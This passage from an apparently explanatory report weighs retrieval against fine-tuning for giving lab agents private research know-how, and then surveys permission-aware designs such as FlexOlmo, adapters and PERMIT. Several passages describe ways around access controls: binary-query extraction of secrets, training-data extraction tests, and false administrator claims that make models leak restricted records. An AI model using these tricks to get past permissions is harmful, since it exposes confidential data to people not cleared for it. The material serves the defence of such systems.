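The Information later reported, citing unnamed people at Google, that the company was relying more on models trained on its internal code. The Decoder explains that this code looks very different from the public code that models usually learn from. According to heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*, Google doesn't intend to release the internal models because of the trade secrets they contain. This matches the rule that an organisation should guard a tuned model as carefully as its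 training data. Several outlets carried the story, all relying on The Information's report.

Capital Brief adds that the internal models can still help Google improve its public models. Engineers could use an internal model to fix training software without exposing many secrets to a public model, but training the public model on text or code from the internal one could pass some of them on. A later section discusses this kind of leakage in sessions with assistants.

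Staff may not prefer a model trained on their company's code. Some Google engineers favour Anthropic's Claude Code, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding*. Google bars most employees from using rival tools for security reasons, but three former employees said that some teams at Google DeepMind use Claude Code, including people working on Gemini. A general model that reads the relevant files may therefore compete with one trained on the company's code, though the preferences of a few engineers are weak evidence.

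OpenAI and Anthropic have described how their data agents retrieve internal information, but neither appears to have published an account of training a model on its own research.

### What each method costs

Retrieval makes every prompt longer, while fine-tuning costs money at each update. Suppose the lab's 10,000 chunks contain 400 tokens each, or 4 million in total, and each search adds five chunks to the prompt. Sturm and colleagues used June 2025 prices for GPT-4o on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service: $2.75 per million input tokens, $27.50 per million training tokens, and $1.70 an hour to keep a tuned model available. Prices for newer models will differ, so the comparison matters more than the dollar amounts.

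The 2,000 extra tokens for each search cost $0.0055. One training pass over the whole store costs $110, and a week of hosting costs about $286. The two methods cost the same when the number of searches between updates is

Q = (T × pₜ + h × pₕ) / (r × pᵢ)

T is the number of training tokens, h the number of hours of hosting and r the number of tokens retrieved per search. The prices are pₜ per training token, pₕ per hour of hosting and pᵢ per input token.

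| Training schedule | Training and hosting | Searches per day for equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | $1,334 per 30 days | 8,100 |
| Weekly | $396 a week | 10,300 |
| Weekly, with ten paraphrases of each chunk | $1,496 a week | 38,800 |
| Daily | $151 a day | 27,400 |

Building the search index costs only about 40 cents, so the table leaves it out. The table also omits the cost of writing the paraphrases. Weekly training would cost a lab of 1,000 people the same as retrieval if each person made about ten searches a day. The lab could save money by training only on new documents each week, but the model would still contain anything the lab had since deleted.

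Agents can make retrieval much more expensive. Suppose an agent searches 20 times during a task and rereads everything it has found after each search. It processes 2,000 retrieved tokens after the first search, 4,000 after the second and 40,000 after the last, for a total of 420,000. That costs about $1.16 per task, so a weekly training run would cost no more than retrieval for about 340 tasks. Suppliers often charge less for text that a model has recently read, in which case it would take more tasks to match the cost of training. Training also saves this money only if the trained model doesn't need to search, and the tests on facts suggest that it usually would.

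Permissions raise the cost of fine-tuning relative to retrieval. If the lab needs a separate model for each of ten projects, hosting alone costs $2,856 a week, whereas one retrieval system can serve all ten.

A large run on rented computers costs far more than these small ones. Training the largest ChipNeMo model would cost about $63,000 at $2.96 per GPU-hour, the rate Sturm and colleagues took from Amazon's prices. Repeating it every week would cost $3.3 million a year, excluding pay for the staff who prepare and test each version.

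For most questions, accuracy matters more than any of these prices. Sturm and colleagues assumed that it costs $1 for a person to find an answer and 10 cents to check a model's answer. At those rates, retrieval pays for its extra tokens if it saves a person one lookup in every 180 searches.

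## Experiments on whether retrieved text can convey research know-how

Retrieval has usually beaten fine-tuning on questions that one document can answer. The better argument for fine-tuning is that it may teach a model know-how, and a lab might accept weaker access control to get that. But if a model can gain the same know-how from written notes, the lab can keep its secrets in an access-controlled store.

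A fair test would start with one model, M, and one record of past work, E, such as several hundred experiments and their results. Researchers would train one copy of the model on E. They would give an untrained copy a set of notes, N(E), drawn from the same record, and compare the two scores on new tasks:

S(M with N(E) in its prompt) and S(M trained on E)

If the first score is at least as high as the second, retrieved text is enough to convey the know-how. Notes could fail to convey a lesson because nobody wrote it down, the search didn't find it, or the model read it but didn't apply it.

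Research lessons are hard to write down because researchers often can't explain their own judgment. Anthropic built the TASTE benchmark from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers. Anthropic looked for cases where people agreed, but it estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time. A written rule for choosing projects would have to capture preferences that experts don't all share.

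They are also hard to search for. Suppose Ben wants to compare two ways of filtering training data. Last year an Alpha experiment on batch size seemed to succeed, but only because its two models had followed different learning-rate schedules. Ben is about to make the same mistake, but the note on that experiment doesn't mention filtering, so he won't find it by searching for "data filters". He would have to search for learning-rate schedules, which he would only do if he already suspected they were a problem.

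The problem grows when a lesson is spread over many records. If a search finds each relevant record with probability r, independently of the others, it finds all m of them with probability r^m. At r = 90%, that is 59% for five records and 12% for 20. In most experiments, the researchers put chosen text straight into the prompt, so they test only whether a model can use notes it has been given.

### Prompts rewritten after each attempt

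*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) compared written instructions with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO, which learns only from the score of each attempt.

GEPA revises a model's prompt and leaves its weights unchanged. The model attempts a few tasks with its current prompt. A language model then reads the attempts, the scores and any error messages, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those few tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool and tests it on a larger set. It chooses the next prompt to revise from those that have the best score on at least one example, so a prompt that handles one unusual problem well can remain a candidate.

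The team tested both methods on Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

| Task | Original prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Using an outside model without revealing private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
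| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

Reinforcement learning used 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used 1,839 to 7,051. GEPA used most of these to check its prompts and learned from only 79 to 737.

GEPA's prompts contain recognisable know-how. Its prompt for HotpotQA says to use the second search to find whatever the first document hints at but doesn't cover. For example, if the question is about a wider region and the first search returns the population of a small parish, the model should search for the region next. An agent searching a lab's archive could use the same advice.

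Training won only on competition mathematics, by six points, or about two of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. This fits the idea that training improves long chains of reasoning in ways that instructions can't, but it is weak evidence. The results that favor text are also uncertain, because reinforcement learning improved HotpotQA by only one point and a better training run might have narrowed the gap. The main runs trained adapters, which captured only part of the benefit in NVIDIA's tests, but Agrawal and colleagues found a similar result when they trained all the weights.

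Prompts developed with GEPA for one model also work in others. Those written for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 62.0, while prompts developed on GPT-4.1 mini itself raised it to 65.2. A lab that changed models could therefore keep most of what it had learned.

A smaller experiment comes closer to specialist engineering. GPT-4o wrote kernels, small programs that do heavy arithmetic, for a type of AMD chip, and could revise each one up to ten times. On average, the kernels used 4.25% of the chip's capacity for vector arithmetic. When GPT-4o could retrieve passages from technical manuals, they used 16.33%. With a single prompt written by GEPA and no retrieval, they used 26.85%. Distilled advice helped more than passages from the manuals, much as Anthropic found when it gave its data agent written guides. However, GEPA could consult the manuals while it revised the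 prompt, and it practised on the same kernels that the team scored.

This way of learning needs many attempts with clear scores. *p1* (2026) finds that whether prompt optimisation succeeds depends on how the scores vary. If two prompts succeed 50% and 55% of the time, a lab would need about 1,600 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of telling them apart. It can run a coding exercise that often, but not a research project that takes a month. Reinforcement learning has the same problem and needed more attempts in these tests.

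### Playbooks that keep growing

GEPA favours short prompts, which can leave out details that an agent needs. *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the notes grow into a long playbook. One model attempts a task, a second extracts lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into short entries. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. Ordinary code adds the entries to the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

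The team tested ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated email, file and other everyday apps. The agent averaged 42.4% without help, 46.0% with worked examples in its prompt, 46.4% with GEPA and 59.4% with ACE. When ACE had feedback on whether the code ran but no access to the correct answers, the agent averaged 57.2%. The main tests compare ACE with other ways of writing prompts, not with training, so they show that text can convey a good deal of operating skill but not whether training would convey more.

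Rewriting the whole set of notes at every step can destroy them. In one run with an earlier method, the notes had reached 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had achieved without notes. ACE avoids this by editing individual entries. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets an agent improve the method of keeping notes as well as the notes themselves. The resulting notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task.

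Poor feedback does more harm. On a test of labelling terms in financial filings, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE updated its playbook during the test without seeing the correct answers. Researchers often get similarly poor feedback. When a project fails, they may not know whether the idea was wrong, the code had a fault or the team stopped too early. If they write a confident note that gives the wrong cause, it will mislead everyone who retrieves it.

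Raw records of failure may also be risky because models could imitate them. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) put earlier attempts at programming problems into models' prompts with true, random or reversed scores. It concludes that learning from such a prompt is closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning. If that holds for research, an agent that reads 20 failed experiments might copy their design. A lesson that states what went wrong should be safer. *TextualRL* (2026) produces lessons by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, then reviews and tests each proposed change before adding it to the shared notes.

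Playbooks suit access control well, because each entry can inherit its sources' permissions, as derived notes do in Liu's design for agent memory. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also suggest deleting entries for privacy or legal reasons. However, if the step that removes duplicates kept an Alpha entry and dropped a similar one from Beta, Chen would lose a lesson she was entitled to read.

### The same material in the prompt and in the weights

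*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes something close to the fair test, although with invented facts. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. They wrote much of it in nonsense words so that the model couldn't already know the answers. For example, a document might state that "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test would ask whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.

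One dataset had 3,600 examples about fictional celebrities. Every training example in the tested group gave the name before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was nearly perfect with the examples in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them. It also did better on syllogisms, which require combining two statements, with examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

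Fine-tuning caught up when the team first had a model read the material and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, then trained on those as well. On a larger set of 2,200 documents, this version often did better than putting documents in the prompt. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the prompt, which held only an eighth of the documents because the full set was repetitive and the model became confused as the prompt grew. Neither method did well when the documents gave only one fact about a category and the model had to infer everything that followed from it.

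An experiment in the appendix is more relevant to know-how because it tests a procedure. Lampinen and colleagues made up rules for transforming mathematical expressions, such as turning bˣ into xᵇ and "sin" into "meep". They showed the model some combinations of rules and tested it on others. With few examples, putting them in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning. Adding more examples to the prompt changed little, while fine-tuning steadily improved with more examples. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they trained on only three datasets of each size. Still, the results suggest that a lab with a handful of examples should put them in the prompt, and that fine-tuning becomes more attractive as the lab collects more.

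*Latent learning* (2025) considers experience that later proves useful for an unplanned purpose, as when a rat explores a maze without a reward and then uses what it learned to reach food. It argues that a model can reuse stored episodes more flexibly than knowledge in its weights, which may stay tied to the task or format in which the model learned it. This favours keeping Ben's old batch-size record as text, though something still has to bring the record to his attention.

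### Whether training adds to retrieval

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tested training and retrieval separately and together. They used 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, with 4,609 multiple-choice questions. Their method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and concepts in a document and then write about how pairs and triples of them are related. They trained Llama 3 8B on the resulting 455 million tokens.

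| Version of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 39.5% |
| Trained on EntiGraph text | 56.2% |
| Original with retrieval | 60.4% |
| Trained, with retrieval | 62.6% |

Training on the original documents alone made the model slightly worse, and training on repeated paraphrases helped much less than training on EntiGraph's text. Training on EntiGraph's text added 16.7 points by itself, and retrieval by itself added 20.9. Together they added 23.1 points, compared with 37.6 if the gains had been independent, so the model could also have looked up most of what it learned in training.

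However, retrieval was easy in this test because each question named the article it was about, and the system found that article 99.6% of the time. Training might add more in a lab where people don't know which document they need. The questions also tested comprehension rather than skill. In one example, the trained model compared a writer's views in two articles without being shown either. A lab would want a model to make such connections, but one example doesn't show how reliably it can.

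Yang and colleagues explain EntiGraph's gains with a simple mathematical model. If a document links A to B and B to C, training on it teaches those two links but not the one between A and C. Writing out the implied link lets the model learn it. Suppose each concept has direct links to an average of λ others, chosen at random. In a large collection, the share of pairs connected by some chain of links is about

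s², where s = 1 − e^(−λs)

That gives 88% for λ = 3, 63% for λ = 2, 10% for λ = 1.2, and close to zero for λ = 1 or below. Rewriting the documents can't supply a connection that they don't imply.

This arithmetic suggests that the loss from compartments can exceed the share of material they hide. If access rules removed half the links at random, λ would fall from 2 to 1 and almost no pairs would remain connected. Real projects keep related documents together, so the loss would be smaller, but it would fall on links between projects. The loss would affect notes as much as training, since both must leave out the same documents.

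### Cartridges and permissions

A method called Cartridges sits between a prompt and a fine-tuned model. When a language model reads a prompt, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and stores them so that it needn't read the text again. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the prompt. For a 128,000-token prompt, a Llama model with 70 billion weights needs 84 gigabytes. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, freeze the model and train a much smaller set of keys and values to take the place of a long document. If C is the document, q a question and Z the cartridge, the aim is

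F(q, with Z loaded) ≈ F(q, with C in the prompt)

Training the cartridge to predict the document's own text made it memorise the document perfectly, but the model then answered other kinds of questions badly. The team therefore had the model quiz itself about the document, then trained the cartridge so that the model gave each next token about the same probability as it would with the document in its prompt. On long-document tests, cartridges performed as well as having the full text in the prompt, while using 38.6 times less memory.

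One of these tests involved a skill, translating from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. The model had to use a 484,000-token textbook that was too long for its prompt. With a cartridge trained on the whole book, the model scored 11 points higher than with the book's first 130,000 tokens in its prompt, on a scale that measures overlap with a correct translation. But the cartridge only matched a prompt containing well-chosen pages. So a model can learn to translate from text in its prompt if someone picks the right pages, and the cartridge mainly removed the need to pick them.

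A lab could attach permissions to cartridges, because each is a separate file that the system loads on demand. It could train one cartridge each for the handbook, Alpha and Beta. The system would load the handbook and Alpha for Ben, the handbook and Beta for Chen, and all three for Ana. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that a model can use several separately trained cartridges together. Ten cartridges could therefore serve all 1,023 combinations of the ten compartments in the Pentagon example, without a separate model for each.

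Each cartridge, however, still has the limits of a fine-tuned model. Dev, who may read only one Alpha document, couldn't use the Alpha cartridge, and the lab would have to retrain the cartridge to remove a document or switch to another model.

### Learning to judge research ideas

Some of the best evidence for training comes from experiments on predicting research results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) described two AI research ideas to a model and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas and results came from conference papers. The training set had 6,000 older pairs, and each of the 1,585 test pairs included an idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

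GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, even with an agent that searched for relevant papers and summarised them. Fine-tuning on the older pairs raised its score to 77%. On 45 pairs about language processing, the fine-tuned system got 64.4% right, compared with 48.9% for the majority view of five experts. The system also scored 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas, so it hadn't merely memorised papers.

Training on bare results worked best. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that led to the right answer, it scored about 48%. They suspect the reasoning was poor because the model couldn't do the task to begin with. The original model couldn't put into words what the fine-tuned model learned from the 6,000 results.

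Part of the improvement may come from more consistent answers rather than better judgment. The team asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite order, and counted the model wrong if its choice changed. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, so a score near 50% may reflect some real ability. Inconsistency could also explain the low starting score in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), where fine-tuning raised Qwen3 8B from 20.13% to 77.1%. With two options, 20% is far worse than guessing, so the original model was probably failing to give usable answers.

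*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports a similar result. Models fine-tuned on publication records judged psychology ideas with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 33.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same pattern held in all eight fields tested. But publication records reflect what editors and reviewers accepted, so the models may have learned what gets published more than which ideas are correct.

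These results don't settle the question, because they don't compare text and fine-tuning on equal terms. Wen and colleagues' search agent could find many papers from the same period as the training pairs, but nobody gave the untrained model the 6,000 results as a searchable collection or had it write a playbook from them. Better text did help GPT-4.1, which scored 42.0% on 600 test pairs without retrieval, 38.8% with the abstracts of retrieved papers and 53.0% with summaries of the full papers. A collection of past comparisons and their outcomes might have helped more.

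Public papers also leave out much of what a lab knows. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The agents' proposals fell well short in both the work they cited and the ideas they put forward. The researchers could draw on their own failed experiments and private discussions. Giving agents records of these might narrow the gap, but it might remain if the agents lack judgment.

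A model trained to judge ideas could leak the findings behind its judgments, even if it could answer only "first" or "second". Chen could ask whether a mixture with 50% code would work better than one with 51%. She would learn whether the best value is above or below that point, and she could halve the range with each further question. Seven reliable answers would be enough to find the best of the 101 whole percentages. Real answers to such close comparisons would be less reliable, but the lab should still apply the strict rule for fine-tuned models.

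### What TasteVal would need

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measure how well a model chooses experiments over a whole project. The model being tested designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. It continues until it has used 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours have passed. Its score is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = computing the expert needed ÷ computing the model needed for the same result

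On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) against the best attempt by any of 24 human experts. Choosing experiments is only part of the job, however, and Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early evidence on another test that AI can't yet automate AI R&D.

TasteVal compares models with people. To show whether retrieved text can convey know-how, it would have to compare versions of one model that differ in their access to a record of past experiments. One version would have no record, a second could search the raw notes, a third would have a playbook distilled from the notes, and a fourth would be fine-tuned on them. A fifth could combine fine-tuning with retrieval. The tasks would have to be similar enough to the past experiments for their lessons to apply, but the answers could not already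 be in the record.

The experiment would also need more tasks. If two versions each had a confidence interval as wide as Opus 5.5's, their multipliers would have to differ by a factor of about 2.6 for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. With 32 tasks, a factor of about 1.6 might be enough. Running every version on the same tasks would also help, because differences in task difficulty would partly cancel out.

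A lab could run a similar test on its own history. It could give each version of the model only the records from before a certain date and ask it to plan later projects whose outcomes the lab already knows, then repeat the test with only the documents Ben may read. The drop in score would show how much useful know-how the access rules keep from him, which none of the published experiments measures.

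### What text has been shown to carry

| Know-how | Result with text | Comparison with training on the same experience |
|---|---|---|
| Operating unfamiliar software | large gain from playbooks | missing from ACE's main tests |
| Planning searches and checking claims | large gain from rewritten prompts | text won, on one small model |
| Applying a new procedure | works from a few examples | training improves with more examples |
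| Long mathematical reasoning | modest gain | training won by about two problems in 30 |
| Judging which research idea will work | little gain from retrieved papers | training won, but the untrained model lacked the same results as text |
| Choosing experiments over a long project | untested | untested |

Retrieved text conveys know-how best when someone can state the lesson as an instruction and quickly check whether it helped. This is true of much of what research agents do now, such as running code, using internal tools and searching old results. For this work, a lab can begin with playbooks and has little reason to train models on its secrets.

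Judging ideas is the most promising use for training, because thousands of past results seem to give a model knowledge that it can't express as a rule. But a lab would need a long record to benefit. Wen and colleagues used 6,000 pairs, and the same data raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%. A single project with a few dozen experiments probably has too few results to train on, and if a lab combined the records of many projects, only the few people cleared for all of them could use the model.

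## FlexOlmo and adapters: trained knowledge that can be switched off

A lab could train a model on many projects' records without restricting it to the few people cleared for every project. Each project's knowledge would have to stay in a part of the model that the system could switch off, as with separate cartridges for the handbook, Alpha and Beta. When Ben moved to Beta, the system would stop loading the Alpha part for him.

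To keep the projects apart, the developer has to decide before training which weights each document may change.

### How FlexOlmo is built

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) designed FlexOlmo for organisations that want to improve a shared model without handing over their data. FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a feedforward network that processes one token at a time. A mixture-of-experts model has several such networks in each layer, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

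Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) trains them separately. It starts with a public model of 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of web text, and gives a copy to each data owner. The owner adds a second feedforward network to every layer, starting from a copy of the public one, and trains only this new expert on the private data, keeping everything inherited from the public model frozen. Because every expert is trained alongside the same frozen network, experts that were never trained together can later work together.

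Each owner also produces a router vector, which starts as the average embedding of a sample of the private documents and changes a little in training. The owner then hands over the expert and the vector but keeps the documents. To assemble the full model, Ai2 puts the experts side by side and stacks their vectors to form the router. For a token that the model represents as x, the score of expert i is rᵢ · x, where rᵢ is its router vector. The layer's output is

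y = Σ pᵢ Mᵢ(x)

The sum runs over the k experts with the highest scores, Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and pᵢ is that expert's share of the total, which grows with its score. The final model has eight experts, including the public one, and uses four for each token.

The operator can leave a dataset out by removing its expert and its router vector. The rest of the model still runs without retraining. Ai2 (2025) writes that data owners "can decide when their data is active in the model".

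### What the experts add

Shi and colleagues trained seven experts on data that stood in for closed collections: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts.

| Test | Public model alone | With all seven experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 60.4 |
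| Average over 31 tasks | 42.4 | 52.4 |

The paper's abstract reports an average relative improvement of 41%, but the averages in the table imply 24%. When the team left out the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo, which keeps the data separate, averaged 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together averaged 51.5. The combined model used twice as much computing, however. A version limited to the same amount of computing as FlexOlmo was trained on only half the data and averaged 46.3.

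A single research project has far too little data to train a FlexOlmo expert. Each expert has about 4 billion weights and was trained on 50 billion tokens, whereas the hypothetical lab's whole store of 10,000 chunks holds about 4 million tokens. FlexOlmo would suit a company that wanted to keep the data of whole divisions separate, or several labs that wanted to share a model.

### What is left after an expert is removed

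Shi and colleagues tested how much text an attacker could extract while an expert is active. They prompted each model with the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and sampled ten continuations of 256 tokens per document. A document counted as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 0.1% for the public model, which had never seen the data, probably because some openings lead predictably to the same text. The rate was 1.6% for a model trained only on the mathematics data and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert.

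That is about 70 documents in 10,000. The team chose the mathematics data because its expert had trained on it three times, which makes extraction easier. The other experts may therefore leak less. But the test detects long copied passages, so it would miss a short fact such as "30% code". Shi and colleagues recommend adding differential privacy when the data is sensitive. For a project's own members, this protection is unnecessary because they are allowed to read the documents anyway.

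*FlexOlmo* doesn't report an extraction test with the expert removed. The argument that nothing would leak rests on the design, since no other expert trained on that data. Two details weaken this argument slightly. First, an optional last step adjusts all the router vectors together, using public text that resembles the private data, so the remaining vectors may carry a faint trace of the missing expert. Skipping this step lowered the average score by only about one point, and a strict lab should skip it. Second, *MetaMoE* (2026) objects that sharing the average embedding of private documents reveals something about them. An average over millions of documents reveals little more than their subject, but for a project with three documents, like Alpha, it could reveal much more.

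*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that freezing the shared layers works for the original kind of training but not for post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. A tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 when training could change them. The method then averages the changed layers across all the experts. If a lab did this, the shared layers would keep some of what the model learned from Alpha's data after the Alpha expert was removed.

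Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, deliberately accept a similar compromise. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each restricted subject and trains the whole model in one run. Training on restricted text always updates the module for that subject, but in their main experiment it also updated the shared weights about half the time. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with Lisp standing in for a company's private code.

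With a module switched off, the model did about as badly on that module's subject as a model that had never trained on it. Fine-tuning on 512 passages restored the ability about as slowly as it developed it in a model that had never had it. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more data to recover part of the ability in either case, since anyone with enough virology papers can teach a model virology. But an attacker can't teach a model the lab's 30% figure without already knowing it, so for such a secret it matters more whether the shared weights retained it. Tests of average ability can't rule out that they kept one short fact.

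*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts. In its final tests, removing them lowered one model's score on the hazardous subject from 82% to 43%, but another's only from 45% to 34%.

### One adapter for each permission group

Adapters can separate knowledge with less compute, because the lab can train them on an existing model. In NVIDIA's tests, they provided only about a quarter of the benefit of full training, so a lab that chooses them may lose much of the benefit it wanted.

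*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) trains one adapter for each group of documents with the same permissions. When a user asks a question, a separate program compares it with samples from each group and ranks the adapters by relevance. It then discards any that the user isn't allowed to use and attaches the most relevant of the rest to the model.

The team used web pages from 21 sites, treating each site as a permission group. They gave the model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 2 means the model was as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

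| Model | Best-matching adapter | Best match with the page's own adapter blocked | Two best-matching adapters combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

Blocking the adapter trained on a set of pages made those pages much harder to predict. Removing some pages and retraining only the adapter that had learned them also worked, raising Llama 2's perplexity on those pages from 1.8 to 11.9. Retraining one adapter took as little as an eightieth of the computing needed to retrain on everything.

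The last column shows a problem for Ana. In three of the four models, combining two adapters gave worse predictions than blocking the right one. The test put combinations at a disadvantage, because each page belonged to a single group and a second adapter could add only noise. Even so, someone with access to both Alpha and Beta might get worse answers than someone with access to neither.

### When Ana needs Alpha and Beta together

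The lab can train the general model on the handbook, since everyone may read it, and train a separate adapter for each project. Ben and Chen then need one adapter each. Ana can also use one at a time, but if she asks whether Alpha's training data overlaps with Beta's tests, neither adapter contains the whole answer.

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to serve someone like her. The system can run both adapters and average their outputs, merge their weights into one adapter beforehand, or use an adapter trained on both groups' documents. The paper measured how far accuracy fell when the system loaded adapters for the wrong subjects. A large drop means the right adapters had taught the model something useful. On short factual questions with Llama 3.1 8B and two permitted groups, the drop was 59 percentage points for the jointly trained adapter,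 20 for averaged outputs and 18 for merged weights. With more than two groups, averaging failed badly and merging got steadily worse.

*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of merging adapters that takes account of the direction of each one's changes, and found no consistent gain. But the merged models answered only about 1% of the factual questions correctly, so the test had little ability to show an improvement.

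Joint training therefore works best, but the number of adapters can grow quickly. Ten projects can be combined in 1,023 ways, and each project appears in 512 (2⁹) of those combinations. If the lab trained an adapter for every combination, withdrawing one Alpha memo would mean retraining 512 adapters. Jayaraman and colleagues expect far fewer combinations in practice. If the lab's staff held only 12 combinations, four of which included Alpha, the lab would retrain four adapters.

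FlexOlmo and GRAM handle combinations better, because ten modules would cover every combination, as ten cartridges would. Roland and colleagues found that using several modules at once did no harm. In FlexOlmo, every private expert alone scored below the public model on nine multiple-choice tests, but the combined model scored higher than the public model, 70.8 to 68.7. However, these tests measured general ability. No part of either model would have trained on Alpha and Beta together, so the model would have to infer any link between the two projects while answering Ana's question.

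Switchable parts also make shared sessions easier. When Ben joins Ana's discussion, the system can turn off Beta and keep Alpha. This satisfies Bhatt and colleagues' strict rule for fine-tuned models without requiring a separate model for Ana and Ben.

Exceptions are harder to handle. Dev, the outside statistician, is allowed to read only one of the three Alpha documents, so the lab would have to split Alpha into two groups and train a separate part on that document. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't support deep hierarchies of groups with arbitrary overlaps. It would be simpler to give Dev no Alpha adapter and let him retrieve the document.

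All these designs rely on ordinary software to decide which parts to load. Jayaraman and colleagues' proof that their system uses only permitted adapters assumes that nobody has tampered with the user's credentials. The router, the program that picks adapters, could also leak protected documents if it was trained on them. *SEQR* (2025) avoids that training by choosing the adapter that responds most strongly to the question.

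### Steering a single model by permission level

Another group of methods gives everyone the same weights and adjusts how the model uses what it has learned. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that privileged knowledge is almost impossible to separate from general abilities without damaging the model. FlexOlmo's news test is evidence against that claim, at least for large and distinct collections.

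Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, work with the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes for each token between one layer and the next. They gave a model the same question with and without a statement of the user's permissions and recorded how the hidden state changed. Most of the change lay in a few directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, whose hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, 13 directions accounted for 80% of it. PERMIT learns a small set of such directions, R, and an adjustment ψₖ for each permission level k. As the model writes, the system replaces each hidden state h in the chosen layers with

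h + α Rᵀ(ψₖ(Rh) − Rh)

where α sets the strength of the adjustment. The weights don't change.

The team tested this on hospital records, with four staff roles and four permission levels for each. The prompt contained the whole record, including fields the user wasn't allowed to see. The table shows how often an answer disclosed restricted information.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
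| No permission rules | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rules written in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 2.5% |

PERMIT hardly affected the quality of permitted answers on Llama and improved it on Qwen. When the researchers added instructions such as a false claim to be an administrator, Llama leaked in 14.0% of cases with written rules and in 1.0% with PERMIT.

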